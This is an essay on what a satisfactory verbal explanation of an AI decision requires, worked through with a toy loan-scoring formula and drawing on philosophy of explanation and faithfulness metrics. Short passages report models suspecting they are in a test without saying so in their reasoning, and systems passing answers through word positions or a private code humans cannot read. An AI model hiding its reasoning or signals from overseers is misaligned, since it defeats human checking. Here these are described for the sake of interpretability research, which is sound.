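# What a satisfactory explanation in words of an AI decision must provide

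## The decision, the question and the kinds of answer

Explaining a decision of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means telling a person, in terms they can follow, why the system produced that output. The output may be a refused loan, a diagnosis or an answer picked from a list. An applicant may ask for an explanation because she wants to contest the result, and an engineer may ask because he suspects a fault. Researchers call the corresponding property of a system explainability. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods for explaining language-processing systems, describes it as the extent to which a model's internal mechanics can be presented to a human in understandable terms. The survey adds that the field has no established technical definition. It attributes much of the confusion to the terms "internal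 mechanics", which can mean what a model has stored or why it made a certain prediction, and "human", which can mean the model's developer or a member of the public.

An explanation can be a chart, a set of importance scores or a causal diagram. Anyone can read an explanation in ordinary sentences, but any person or language model can also write one without knowing how the AI reached the decision.

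### A refused loan

A lender scores every application with one formula:

s = income band − missed payment − 2 × (high debt × short time in job)

The income band runs from 0 to 3. Each of the other entries is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if not, so the product in the brackets is 1 only for someone with both high debt and a short time in the job. The lender approves the loan at a score of 1 or more, refers the file to a human officer at 0, and refuses the loan at −1 or below. The application form also records a postcode, which the formula does not use.

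One applicant has an income band of 2, one missed payment, high debt and a short time in her job. Her score is 2 − 1 − 2 × (1 × 1) = −1. The lender refuses her, and she asks why.

This toy example is useful because anyone can check a proposed explanation against the formula. Real neural networks have no such readable formula. They have millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure, and nobody has attached a meaning to these numbers.

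### What a network does between input and output

A neural network turns an input list of numbers into an output list through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer while processing an input, so it differs from applicant to applicant. In a language model, the input numbers stand for pieces of text called tokens, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The model writes by repeating this step, one token at a time.

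A small network with one layer of three units between input and output can do the lender's arithmetic. The first unit adds high debt and short time in job, each with a weight of 1, then adds the constant −1 and turns negatives into zero. Its result is 1 when both entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. The other two units pass on the income band and the missed payment. Every weight on the postcode is 0. The output unit weights the three results by −2, 1 and −1. The refused applicant produces middle-layer activations of (1, 2, 1), so the output is −2 + 2 − 1 = −1.

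If the lender answered her by printing these numbers, everything on the sheet would be correct, and a patient reader could recompute the refusal by hand. But she would not know that the first 1 stands for debt and a new job occurring together, or that the 2 counts in her favour. The numbers from a trained network would be much harder for her to interpret, because a layer may have thousands of units and each item of information is usually spread over many of them (a distributed representation). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a report from the company that develops the Claude language models, describes activations as long lists of numbers that its own researchers cannot easily decode. Lyu and colleagues consider the extreme case of a copy of all of a model's weights, which would be a perfectly faithful explanation but one that no audience would find plausible, meaning understandable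 and convincing.

The sheet does not show which numbers mattered to the refusal or what would have happened if they had been different. Philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what it takes to provide this information.

### The thing explained and the thing that explains

They call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and the statements that explain it the explanans. It is useful to be exact about the explanandum, because a statement that accounts for the applicant's precise score may contain more than is needed to explain her refusal. If her income band were 1, for example, her score would be −2, and the lender would still refuse her.

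On James Woodward's theory, which he set out at length in a book of 2003, an explanans explains because it shows how the explanandum would change if someone changed something else. As the review of *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts the thesis, the possibility of intervention and manipulation is essential to both causation and explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give such an explanation a standard form:

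X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The first line states the actual values, the second a general relationship, and the third the outcome that follows. For the loan, the first line holds the applicant's entries, g is the scoring formula and the cut-offs, and y is the refusal. Hitchcock and Woodward add two conditions. The stated values must be true, or nearly true, of the case, and the relationship must still hold under at least some changes to the X values that would change Y. The relationship need not be a law of nature, which Carl Hempel's older model of explanation required. Their example is a rough formula for the height of a plant, with terms for water, fertiliser and unknown error. It explains the height, though only shallowly, if it gives approximately the right change in height when a gardener changes the water or the fertiliser.

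Not every change counts as an intervention. Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, describes the right kind as "surgical" and sets four requirements for an intervention I on a factor X with respect to an outcome Y:

- I alone fixes the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this rule if patients recover because someone gave them a pill, whatever was in it.
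- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

These conditions are easy to meet with software, because a clerk can change one field of the application and run the formula again. In an applicant's life, several things usually change together. If she paid off her debts by moving to a better-paid job, both her debt and her income band would change, and the lender's new decision would not show the effect of the debt alone.

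Retyping one field at a time gives these results:

| Change to her application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Refusal |
| No missed payment | 0 | Referral |
| Income band 3 | 0 | Referral |
| Income band 1 | −2 | Refusal |
| Low debt | 1 | Approval |
| Long time in job | 1 | Approval |
| Another postcode | −1 | Refusal |

Each row answers what Woodward calls a what-if-things-had-been-different question. The last row shows how the theory excludes irrelevant facts. Woodward and Lauren Ross, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, give the example of the electric field around a charged wire. The field depends on the wire's shape and on the charge along it, so both belong in the explanation. The wire's colour does not, because repainting the wire would not change the field. The applicant's postcode is irrelevant for the same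 reason.

Someone who had only the lender's past decisions could easily conclude that the postcode affected them, because refusals will cluster in certain postcodes if incomes are lower there. Woodward illustrates this mistake with a barometer. Its reading goes together with storms because air pressure drives both, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. People who look inside a network can make a related mistake. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model may not use everything it encodes, and they cite an experiment in which language models encoded features, such as tense and number, that were irrelevant to the task. An investigator who found the postcode among a network's activations would still have to change it there and see whether the decision changed before she could call it a reason for the refusal.

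Some relationships also hold over a wider range of cases than others. Under Hooke's law, a spring's pull grows in proportion to its extension, but only until the spring is overstretched. Short sentences about decisions tend to have similar limits. For example, "High debt lowers the score by two points" may be true only of applicants who have been in their job for a short time. A customer who took it as a general rule would then be wrong about her brother, who has had the same employer for ten years.

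One objection to Woodward's theory is that it is circular, because his definition of an intervention already refers to causes. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything simpler, but replies that testing whether X causes Y requires knowledge of other causal links, not of the one being tested. That reply seems enough for a computer program, since the engineer knows what retyping a field does before she knows how the field affects the decision. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake raise a more far-reaching objection. They argue that if explanations are better for answering more what-if questions, the most detailed one must always be the best. On that reasoning, the applicant should be content with the printed weights, from which one can in principle work out the decision for any application. Woodward has since replied, but the objection is still a good reason to use intervention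 to test whether a factor belongs in an explanation, and to look elsewhere for a rule on how many factors to mention and to whom.

### Four ways of arriving at a sentence

Suppose the lender drops the formula and has a language model read each application and write a decision. The applicant asks why, and the reply is, "High debt together with a short time in your job weighed most against you." At least four procedures could have produced that sentence, and each gives her different grounds for believing it.

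The model may have written the explanation after deciding. In that case, it wrote "refuse", someone asked for the reason, and it generated more text. Lyu and colleagues list this kind of self-explanation as predict-then-explain. The model generates the explanation from a text that already contains the refusal, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the explanation matches what led to the refusal. A model trained on large amounts of human writing could give a respectable reason for turning down a loan even if its decision had depended on something else.

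In the reverse order, explain-then-predict, the model reasons through the application in writing before it states the decision. This written reasoning is called its chain of thought. A language model produces each word based on everything written so far, so the chain of thought can influence the decision. An experimenter can check whether it does by changing a line and letting the model continue. The chain of thought may still leave things out. Before release, Anthropic puts its models through simulated emergencies, and the models sometimes write that the scene looks like a test. In other runs they didn't write this, but Anthropic's researchers found signs of the same suspicion in the models' activations, using a method that itself makes errors.

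That method is the natural language autoencoder, in which a second model writes the text. One network turns an activation into a passage of English. Another receives only the passage and tries to rebuild the activation, and training rewards the pair for a close match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the English replaces the compressed numerical code in an ordinary autoencoder. In the baseline set-up of *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the input is the activation at a single token, taken from layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Such a passage therefore describes one point in the computation, whereas the applicant asked about the whole path from her form to the refusal. Because the reward depends on rebuilding the activation, a passage could also score well by mentioning a postcode that the activation encodes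 but that played no part in the decision. Anthropic also reports that the passages sometimes contain invented details.

Finally, the sentence may come from researchers who studied the network's internal workings. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation down into a weighted sum of components from a learned dictionary, and people then inspect and name the components. Anthropic acknowledges that the output of such tools is still complicated and that trained researchers have to interpret it. Researchers can then test a candidate component by changing its value. In the three-unit network above, they would set the first unit from 1 to 0, watch the score rise from −1 to 1, and conclude that the combination of debt and a new job had tipped the decision. People choose the words at the end of this procedure, so the explanation can still be wrong if someone names a component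 badly or leaves out one that mattered.

Four criteria determine whether the applicant has a satisfactory answer, however the lender produced its sentence. Faithfulness means that what the sentence conveys about how the system reached its decision is true of that system. Completeness is how much the sentence includes of what produced the decision, measured against a stated standard. Contrast means that the sentence cites what made the difference between the refusal and the particular outcome the applicant had expected instead. Fit depends on what she already knows and what she wants to do with the answer.

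## Faithfulness: being true of the computation that produced the decision

An explanation is faithful to the degree that its claims about how the system reached a decision are true. If the lender tells the refused applicant that the combination of high debt and a short time in her job counted against her, the explanation is faithful, because the formula took off two points for that combination. Blaming her postcode would be unfaithful, because the formula does not use it.

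The postcode explanation could still be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, especially if the lender added that many borrowers in her street had defaulted. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should define and test plausibility and faithfulness separately. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that he takes to reflect the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing in it would make him suspicious.

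An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to another customer with the same name. Without it her score would be 0, and the lender should have referred her to a human officer. "The missed payment on your file lowered your score by one point" is still true of what the formula did, and it lets her spot the mistake. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against grading explanations by the reasons people would give for the right answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues treat agreement with those marks as a measure of plausibility only, since it does not establish that the model relied on the same passages.

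A justification gives good grounds for a decision, whether or not they played any part in it. The lender might point out that the repayments would have taken half the applicant's income. That could be a good reason to refuse the loan, but the formula has no term for repayments, so that reason played no part in the refusal. The two-point deduction, by contrast, is a faithful explanation even if nobody has found that indebted people in new jobs default more often.

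Sincerity depends on what the speaker believes. A clerk who learned from an old manual that postcodes count would be sincere but wrong in citing the applicant's postcode. Another clerk might cite the applicant's debt and new job just to end the call, believing that neither mattered, and happen to be right. Because faithfulness depends on what produced the decision, a tester can check a language model's explanation for it without first settling whether the model believes anything.

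The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also separates faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a question-answering system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

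### The assumptions behind existing tests

If an explanation can agree with people or be useful to them without being faithful, a tester has to compare it with the system. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use in 2020, but left open whether they were sound. The lender's formula is simple enough to check the assumptions against.

The first, called the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. The assumption also supports a more direct test. If the explanation can itself make decisions, as a short list of rules can, the tester counts how often its decisions match the model's. If the explanation is a sentence, people can try to work out the model's decision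 from the sentence and the input alone.

Under the Prediction Assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so similar cases with similar outcomes should receive similar explanations. The formula violates this assumption. An applicant in income band 0 with a missed payment, high debt and a short time in her job scores −3. With a long time in her job she would score −1, and the lender would still refuse her. The two cases differ in one entry and end in the same decision, but the deduction for debt and a new job applies only to the first. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) also points out that if explanations are rewarded for staying the same, the best explanation is one that never changes. A lender could then get a perfect score by writing "We considered your whole application" to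 every applicant.

The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It underlies erasure tests, in which the tester deletes the parts marked as important and expects the decision to change. Contributions to the loan score are not independent, because high debt lowers the score only if the applicant is also new to her job.

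Since such assumptions rarely hold in full, a critic can nearly always find a case in which an explanation method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg saw researchers doing this repeatedly and thought it unproductive. They argued that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it will diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adopts this graded view for descriptions of a network's internal states.

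Leaving information out of an explanation does not make it false, which weakens the argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. "With low debt, we would have approved you" is incomplete because it omits most of the formula, but it is strictly true. Testers still need degrees for general statements that hold only for some applicants, and for explanations that mix true claims with false ones. A method that explains 95 refusals in 100 correctly may still be wrong about a particular applicant's, so the relevant figure for her is how often it is right in cases like hers.

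### What readers take an explanation to assert

An explanation can't be tested for faithfulness unless we know what it claims. In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" because it did not specify this. They studied systems in which a selector picks words out of a text and a predictor makes a decision from those words. Researchers had accepted the picked words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else.

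Jacovi and Goldberg showed how this could go wrong with a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector might reach a negative verdict because of the word "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same verdict. A lender could do the same with two programs. The first reads the whole application, decides to refuse it because of the postcode, and forwards only the missed payment to a second program that refuses anyone who has one. The lender could then truthfully say "Our decision program saw only your missed payment", and the applicant would wrongly conclude that the missed payment was the reason for the refusal.

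The selector may also encode the answer in which words it picks, for example by picking words near the start of the text for one verdict and near the end for the other. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the systems' decisions from only the positions of the picked words. For one system, it was correct on about 69% of film reviews, where chance would give 50%, but did no better than chance on reports of medical trials. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor used the positions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns of a similar failure, in which one network of a natural language autoencoder uses words as a private code that the other network can read but humans cannot.

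Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a good explanation must accurately describe the causal chain behind the decision, and that this chain must match the one people understand the explanation to describe. They call the combination aligned faithfulness. They proposed reversing the order of the two-part systems, so that the predictor decides from the full text before the selector looks for a portion that leads the predictor to the same decision. A final check confirms that it does. Readers can then safely take the portion as evidence that supports the decision, but not as all the evidence the predictor used.

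They did not think that a more plausible explanation would have solved the problem. The person asking wants to know how the system decided, and she can then judge for herself whether its steps were sensible. If the decision was a mistake, a persuasive explanation makes it harder for her to find out.

The 2021 proposal suits explanations in words, because a sentence usually conveys more than it states. "We refused you because of your missed payment" leads most people to believe that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, when in fact the applicant would have got a referral. Readers differ, though, and no lender could write a faithful sentence if one customer's careless reading could make it unfaithful. A workable standard is what an ordinary applicant would conclude from the sentence, which the lender can find out by asking some applicants. They would tell the lender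 what the sentence means to them, but the formula would still determine whether that is true.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Suppose a second lender obtains the first lender's results for every possible application and puts them in a table. Leaving the postcode aside, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations of entries, so the table has 32 rows, each with a score and a decision. The second lender's computer finds the row that matches an application and returns the result, so both lenders give every applicant the same result.

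Both lenders could truthfully tell the refused applicant, "With low debt, we would have approved you." This is a claim about behaviour, which outputs go with which inputs. Only the first lender could truthfully tell her, "We took off two points because you have high debt and a new job." This is a claim about mechanism, the steps from input to output, and the second lender's computer took off no points. The Model Assumption rules out this difference, because it implies that systems that always make the same decisions must reason in the same way.

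*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness by behaviour, so that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees the model's answer to a question, with and without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. This is a reasonable test of much that people want from an explanation. However, the sentence about two points would pass it at the second lender too, even though it is false there, because it would help customers predict the results in the table.

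*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* leans towards explanations that describe a model's mechanism. It cites an earlier finding that some explanation methods produce the same output even after a model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Such output cannot explain anything about the model. A stricter standard would require researchers to derive predictions from an explanation and check a sample of them by intervening on the model.

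Changing the inside of the two lenders' systems does have different effects. If an engineer reduces the first lender's deduction from two points to one, the applicant's score rises to 0, and the chances of approval improve for everyone else with high debt and a new job. The second lender's system has no deduction to change. An engineer could edit the applicant's row, but that would help only people with exactly the same entries.

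Whether an explanation must be true of a system's mechanism or only of its behaviour depends on its use. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies needs only true claims about behaviour, whether the lender adds up points or looks up a row in a table. An inspector who wants to know whether the postcode ever affects a decision can also rely on behaviour, provided that he can test enough applications. An engineer who has to repair a bad rule needs to know the mechanism. In practice, anyone who relies on a system in untested conditions needs to know it too. If both lenders introduced an income band 4, the first lender's formula would still produce a score, but the second lender's table would have no row for it. A tester can try all 32 combinations of entries, but nobody can try every text that a user might type into a language model, so confidence about its behaviour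 on new texts rests partly on beliefs about its mechanism.

### Three formulas and one refusal

Most automatic tests of faithfulness concern behaviour. They need a number, here called f, that is higher when the system favours the decision more strongly. For a refusal by the first lender, f can be −s, the loan score with its sign reversed, which is 1 for the applicant. The explanation is either a list of weights φ, one for each entry on the form, or a set R of entries cited as reasons. Yeh and colleagues proposed the first of the following formulas, and DeYoung and colleagues the other two, building on earlier work:

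infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

In the first formula, x is the application and I is the list of amounts that the tester subtracts from its entries. The product φ·I multiplies each weight by the amount subtracted from its entry and adds up the results, which gives the change in f that the weights predict. The formula squares the gap between the predicted and the actual change, and E averages the result over all the values of I the tester tries, so lower infidelity is better.

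If the tester sets one of the applicant's entries at a time to 0, weights of −1 for the income band, 1 for the missed payment, 2 for high debt and 2 for a short time in the job predict every change in f exactly, so their infidelity is 0. But if the tester sets debt and job to 0 together, these weights predict that f will fall by 4, and it falls by only 2. Weights of 1 each for debt and job would predict this joint change correctly, but not the single ones. If the tester changes debt alone, job alone and both together equally often, the weights with the lowest infidelity are 4/3 each, and they predict none of the three changes correctly. Yeh and colleagues show more generally that several well-known methods for assigning weights are each optimal for a different choice of changes.

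Sufficiency measures how much support for the decision disappears when the tester keeps only the cited entries, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when the tester removes them, so higher is better. With removed entries set to 0, four possible explanations of the refusal come out as follows:

| Cited reason | f with only this kept | Sufficiency | f with this removed | Comprehensiveness |
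|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High debt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| High debt and short time in job | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Postcode | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Missed payment" is a better explanation than "high debt" by sufficiency but a worse one by comprehensiveness. High debt scores the same on sufficiency as the unused postcode, since debt alone causes no deduction. It scores higher than the postcode on comprehensiveness, but also the same as the full combination, because removing either half of the combination cancels the whole deduction.

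The choice of 0 for removed entries also matters. A 0 means no missed payment, low debt and a long time in the job, but it also puts the applicant in the lowest income band, which is why the missed payment alone appears to be enough for a refusal. If the tester left her income band at 2, her score with only the missed payment would be 1, and the lender would approve the loan. The two formulas would still rank "missed payment" and "high debt" in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues presented their formulas as a first version and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

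### One requirement or several

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a case with four input features in which all three formulas conflict. Of three lists of weights, one does best on infidelity, another on sufficiency (if the tester treats the two highest-weighted features as the cited reasons) and the last on comprehensiveness. They trace such conflicts to choices that every test involves, which they set out in a general formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

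faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and ν is the set of comparisons, with the frequency of each. Each comparison ω pairs the original input with an altered one. The assessment rule ℓ turns the model's scores on the two inputs into a mark for the explanation, and the aggregation rule A combines the marks into one number. The three formulas fit the scheme like this, with signs arranged so that higher is always better:

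| Test | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input before and after each change the tester tries | Minus the squared gap between predicted and actual change in f | Average |
| Sufficiency | The full input and the cited entries alone | f for the cited entries alone, minus f for the full input | Average of one mark |
| Comprehensiveness | The full input and the input without the cited entries | f for the full input, minus f without the cited entries | Average of one mark |

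Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form, and each version ranks explanations exactly as the original did. They argue that the tests express one requirement that leaves some things unspecified. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. American lenders, for example, must send a notice after refusing credit. If the notice says only "missed payment", it could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, which sufficiency tests. On this view, a lender should choose the test according to the explanation's purpose.

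They contrast their view with two others. The first is that the tests imperfectly measure a single quantity, so better measurement would bring their results closer together. That cannot be right for the loan, where the rankings reverse even though the arithmetic is exact. The second is that people who talk about faithfulness have different concepts in mind, as they often do with fairness.

Some recent work on language models fits the idea that faithfulness covers several concepts. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) found that two automatic judges rated 83% and 70% of the same written reasoning as faithful. Young attributes the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and the stricter, related concept of treating it as a reason for the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes the dimensions behind earlier tests as conceptually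 orthogonal. Its own measure correlated with them at only about 0.10 to 0.30, for one model on one set of logic questions.

Weak correlations could result from rival concepts of faithfulness, tests of different claims, or error, and the correlations alone do not show which. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports what looks like a case of error. A measure of how much a model needs its written reasoning gave the lower value to the more faithful of two models, and the paper attributes this to a bias in the measure.

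The general formula itself gives a better reason for doubt. Shanklin and colleagues allow the assessment rule to use the model only through its scores on the two inputs. Since the two lenders produce the same score for every application, every test of this form must give an explanation the same mark at both, and so cannot reveal that the two-point deduction is real at one lender and fictitious at the other. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that someone might require the internal computation to run through the explanation, and they limit their conclusion to lists of weights and cited features. Their argument is convincing within that limit, but beyond it, comparing the model's scores cannot test its mechanism, whichever inputs are chosen.

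Faithfulness can still have a single definition, the degree to which what an explanation conveys is true of the system. A complete sentence usually makes clear which facts would make it true. A tester can check "With low debt, we would have approved you" by rerunning the application with only the debt entry changed, but she has to look at the formula to check "We took off two points". A published faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state which claim they tested and which comparisons they used.

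## Completeness: how much must be said

"With low debt, we would have approved you" is a faithful answer to the refused applicant, but it leaves out her income, her missed payment and her short time in her job. How complete it is depends on the standard used, and some standard is necessary because nobody could list every cause of the refusal. Those causes include a manager's choice of a two-point deduction and the computer's electricity supply.

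### Explanations that guarantee the outcome

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) set a very demanding standard in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They required an explanation to be true, to include at least one general law, and to logically entail the outcome. They argued that an explanation is therefore fully adequate only if someone who had it early enough could have used it to predict the outcome.

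The lender's formula can serve in place of a law of nature. The formula, the cut-offs and the applicant's four relevant entries together guarantee the refusal. "You have high debt and a short time in your job" does not guarantee it, because someone with both of these, an income band of 3 and no missed payment would score 3 − 0 − 2 = 1 and get the loan.

Hempel and Oppenheim knew that most everyday explanations fall short in this way. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed doesn't give enough information to have predicted the accident. Some gaps are easy to fill, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. But a critic who traces peculiarities in an artist's work to a neurosis cannot supply the laws that would connect them, so the explanation at best points to a correlation and a direction for research. A short sentence about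 the loan is like the sugar example, since the lender can supply the rest on request, but one about a large neural network is usually closer to the critic's explanation.

In 1965, Hempel described more precisely how an explanation can fall short. He called an explanation partial if it guarantees only a broader description of the event than the one in the question. His example was a slip of the pen that Freud had traced to an unconscious wish. At most, the wish implied that Freud would make some slip that expressed it, not that he would make this one. In the same sense, the applicant's income band, debt and short time in her job only partially explain her refusal. They guarantee a score of 0 or less, so they fully explain why the lender did not approve the loan. But without the missed payment, the lender would have referred her to an officer instead of refusing her.

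### The whole story and information about it

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, kept the complete account as an ideal but did not require actual explanations to match it. His ideal explanatory text for an event covers, at every level of analysis, every link in the network of causes that led to it, along with the mechanisms and the derivations of the laws involved. The text would be infinite if time were infinitely divisible. An actual explanation succeeds to the extent that it helps someone answer questions about this text.

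On Railton's account, a statement can explain by giving information about the ideal text, even if it is not an extract from that text. If a biologist says that a lobster is blue because of a very rare random mutation, she tells her listeners what kind of process the text would describe and roughly how probable the result was. Railton therefore placed explanations on a continuum and declined to draw a line between explaining and failing to explain. He accepted that even "the ideal text contains more than 100 words" gives a little information about the text and so belongs at the very bottom of the continuum. He admitted that he had no satisfactory measure of the information explanations convey, so his account cannot be used to calculate a completeness score for a refusal letter.

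Railton's ideal does help describe what is missing for a neural network. Scientists usually lack most of the ideal text for an event, whereas a printout of a network's weights and activations gives one level of its text in full. But for Railton, complete understanding requires being able to produce any part of the text, including the higher-level parts missing from the printout. He added that someone with this ability would still adjust how much information they gave to suit the occasion.

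Lewis (1986) asked for less in *Causal Explanation*, where explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, as well as the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Answers to the question of why something happened are therefore always partial, though some are more complete than others. People who pick out different items as "the cause" may agree completely about the history and disagree only about which part of it matters for their purposes.

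Lewis listed several ways to explain badly, some of which concern how much is said. A true explanation may rule out too few possibilities, as "Your score was too low" does. It may leave open possibilities that are too different from one another, as in "Your income, your debts or your payment record counted against you." It may also give the listener more than she can handle, as a printout of the model's weights would.

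Lewis also counted negative information as explanatory. "Your postcode played no part" tells the applicant what the history of her refusal does not include. Woodward's test excludes the postcode as a reason, but on Lewis's account the lender may still need to mention it, because he regarded leaving a listener's mistaken beliefs uncorrected as a failing in an explainer.

### Whether more detail is better

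A model that explains how a system works must reveal some details of the underlying mechanism, according to a requirement that Carl Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2011. The model need not describe all of them, and describing more does not in itself make it more explanatory. Critics have attributed a different view to mechanists, philosophers who explain what a system does by describing its parts and how they work together. On that view, every added detail improves an explanation, which seems to follow if the complete account is an ideal. Siegel and Craver (2023) cite the 2011 requirement in rejecting the charge in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*.

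According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that people have good practical reasons to leave details out. The notes raise the question of how to understand an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever realise.

Which details an explanation needs depends partly on the question. Siegel and Craver describe a woman who heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it bursts. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume, helps explain why the balloon burst. It cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because that is the regularity the law describes. Explaining that requires mentioning molecules. Similarly, the lender's formula explains the refusal, but it does not explain how the three-unit network follows the formula.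 An engineer who asks about that needs to hear about the units and their weights.

Michael Strevens goes further and argues that an explanation should leave out details that made no difference to the event, however much room there is. His method, the kairetic account, starts with a set of statements about causes that together guarantee the event. It then removes every statement not needed to guarantee the event, and makes the rest as general as possible while the event still follows. An explanation of the refusal would therefore leave out the postcode and the clerk's name. The applicant's exact income band, band 2, helped produce her score, but the explanation would give it as "income band 2 or lower", because the lender would also have refused her in band 0 or 1.

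This process has to stop before the explanation becomes empty. Of the 32 possible combinations of entries, 8 lead to refusal, and "You have one of the eight combinations that we refuse" guarantees the outcome but helps no one. The eight refusals also don't all have the same cause. For example, the two-point deduction plays no part in the refusal of an applicant in income band 0 with a missed payment, low debt and a long time in the job. To rule out such explanations, Strevens requires cohesion, which means that the cases an explanation covers must produce the outcome in causally similar ways.

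The removal step can also delete the actual cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Billy breaks a bottle with a stone, and Suzy's stone would have broken it if his had not. Someone could drop Billy's throw from the description, keep Suzy's, and still derive that the bottle broke. Strevens needs a further assumption about how the two throws differ causally to prevent this.

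Even with these difficulties, it is better to judge an explanation by whether it identifies what made a difference than by how much detail it gives, because the printed weights would always give the most detail. Researchers who study AI systems have turned the idea of making a difference into exact standards, but these differ on what a complete account of her refusal would contain.

### Contributions that add up

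One standard treats the score as a total and requires an explanation to account for all of it. Its best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share out the winnings of a team. The tester chooses a baseline application and changes its entries to the applicant's values one at a time. She does this in every possible order and averages the change in the score that each entry brings. As a formula, the contribution of entry i is:

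φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [s(S and i) − s(S)]

Here n is the number of entries, and S runs through every set of entries that does not contain i. The term s(S) is the score when the entries in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The factor in the first brackets is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the entries in S come before i.

Suppose every baseline entry is 0, which gives a score of 0. Changing the income band always adds 2 points, and changing the missed payment always subtracts 1. Changing debt subtracts 2 only if the tester has already changed the time in the job. That happens in half of the orders, so debt contributes −1 on average, as does the time in the job. The postcode contributes 0.

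| Baseline | Income band | Missed payment | High debt | Short time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries 0 (score 0) | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Income band 2, other entries 0 (score 2) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

In each row, the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Her income contributes two points against one baseline and nothing against the other, so a list of contributions means little unless the lender also states the baseline.

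A bigger problem is that the list does not show how debt and a new job combine. A lender that used the simpler formula s = income band − missed payment − high debt − short time in job would produce the same contributions in both rows. At that lender, low debt would raise the applicant's score to 0 and get her a referral. At the lender that refused her, it would raise her score to 1 and get her the loan. She therefore cannot tell from the list whether paying off her debts would get her the loan, even though the list accounts for every point.

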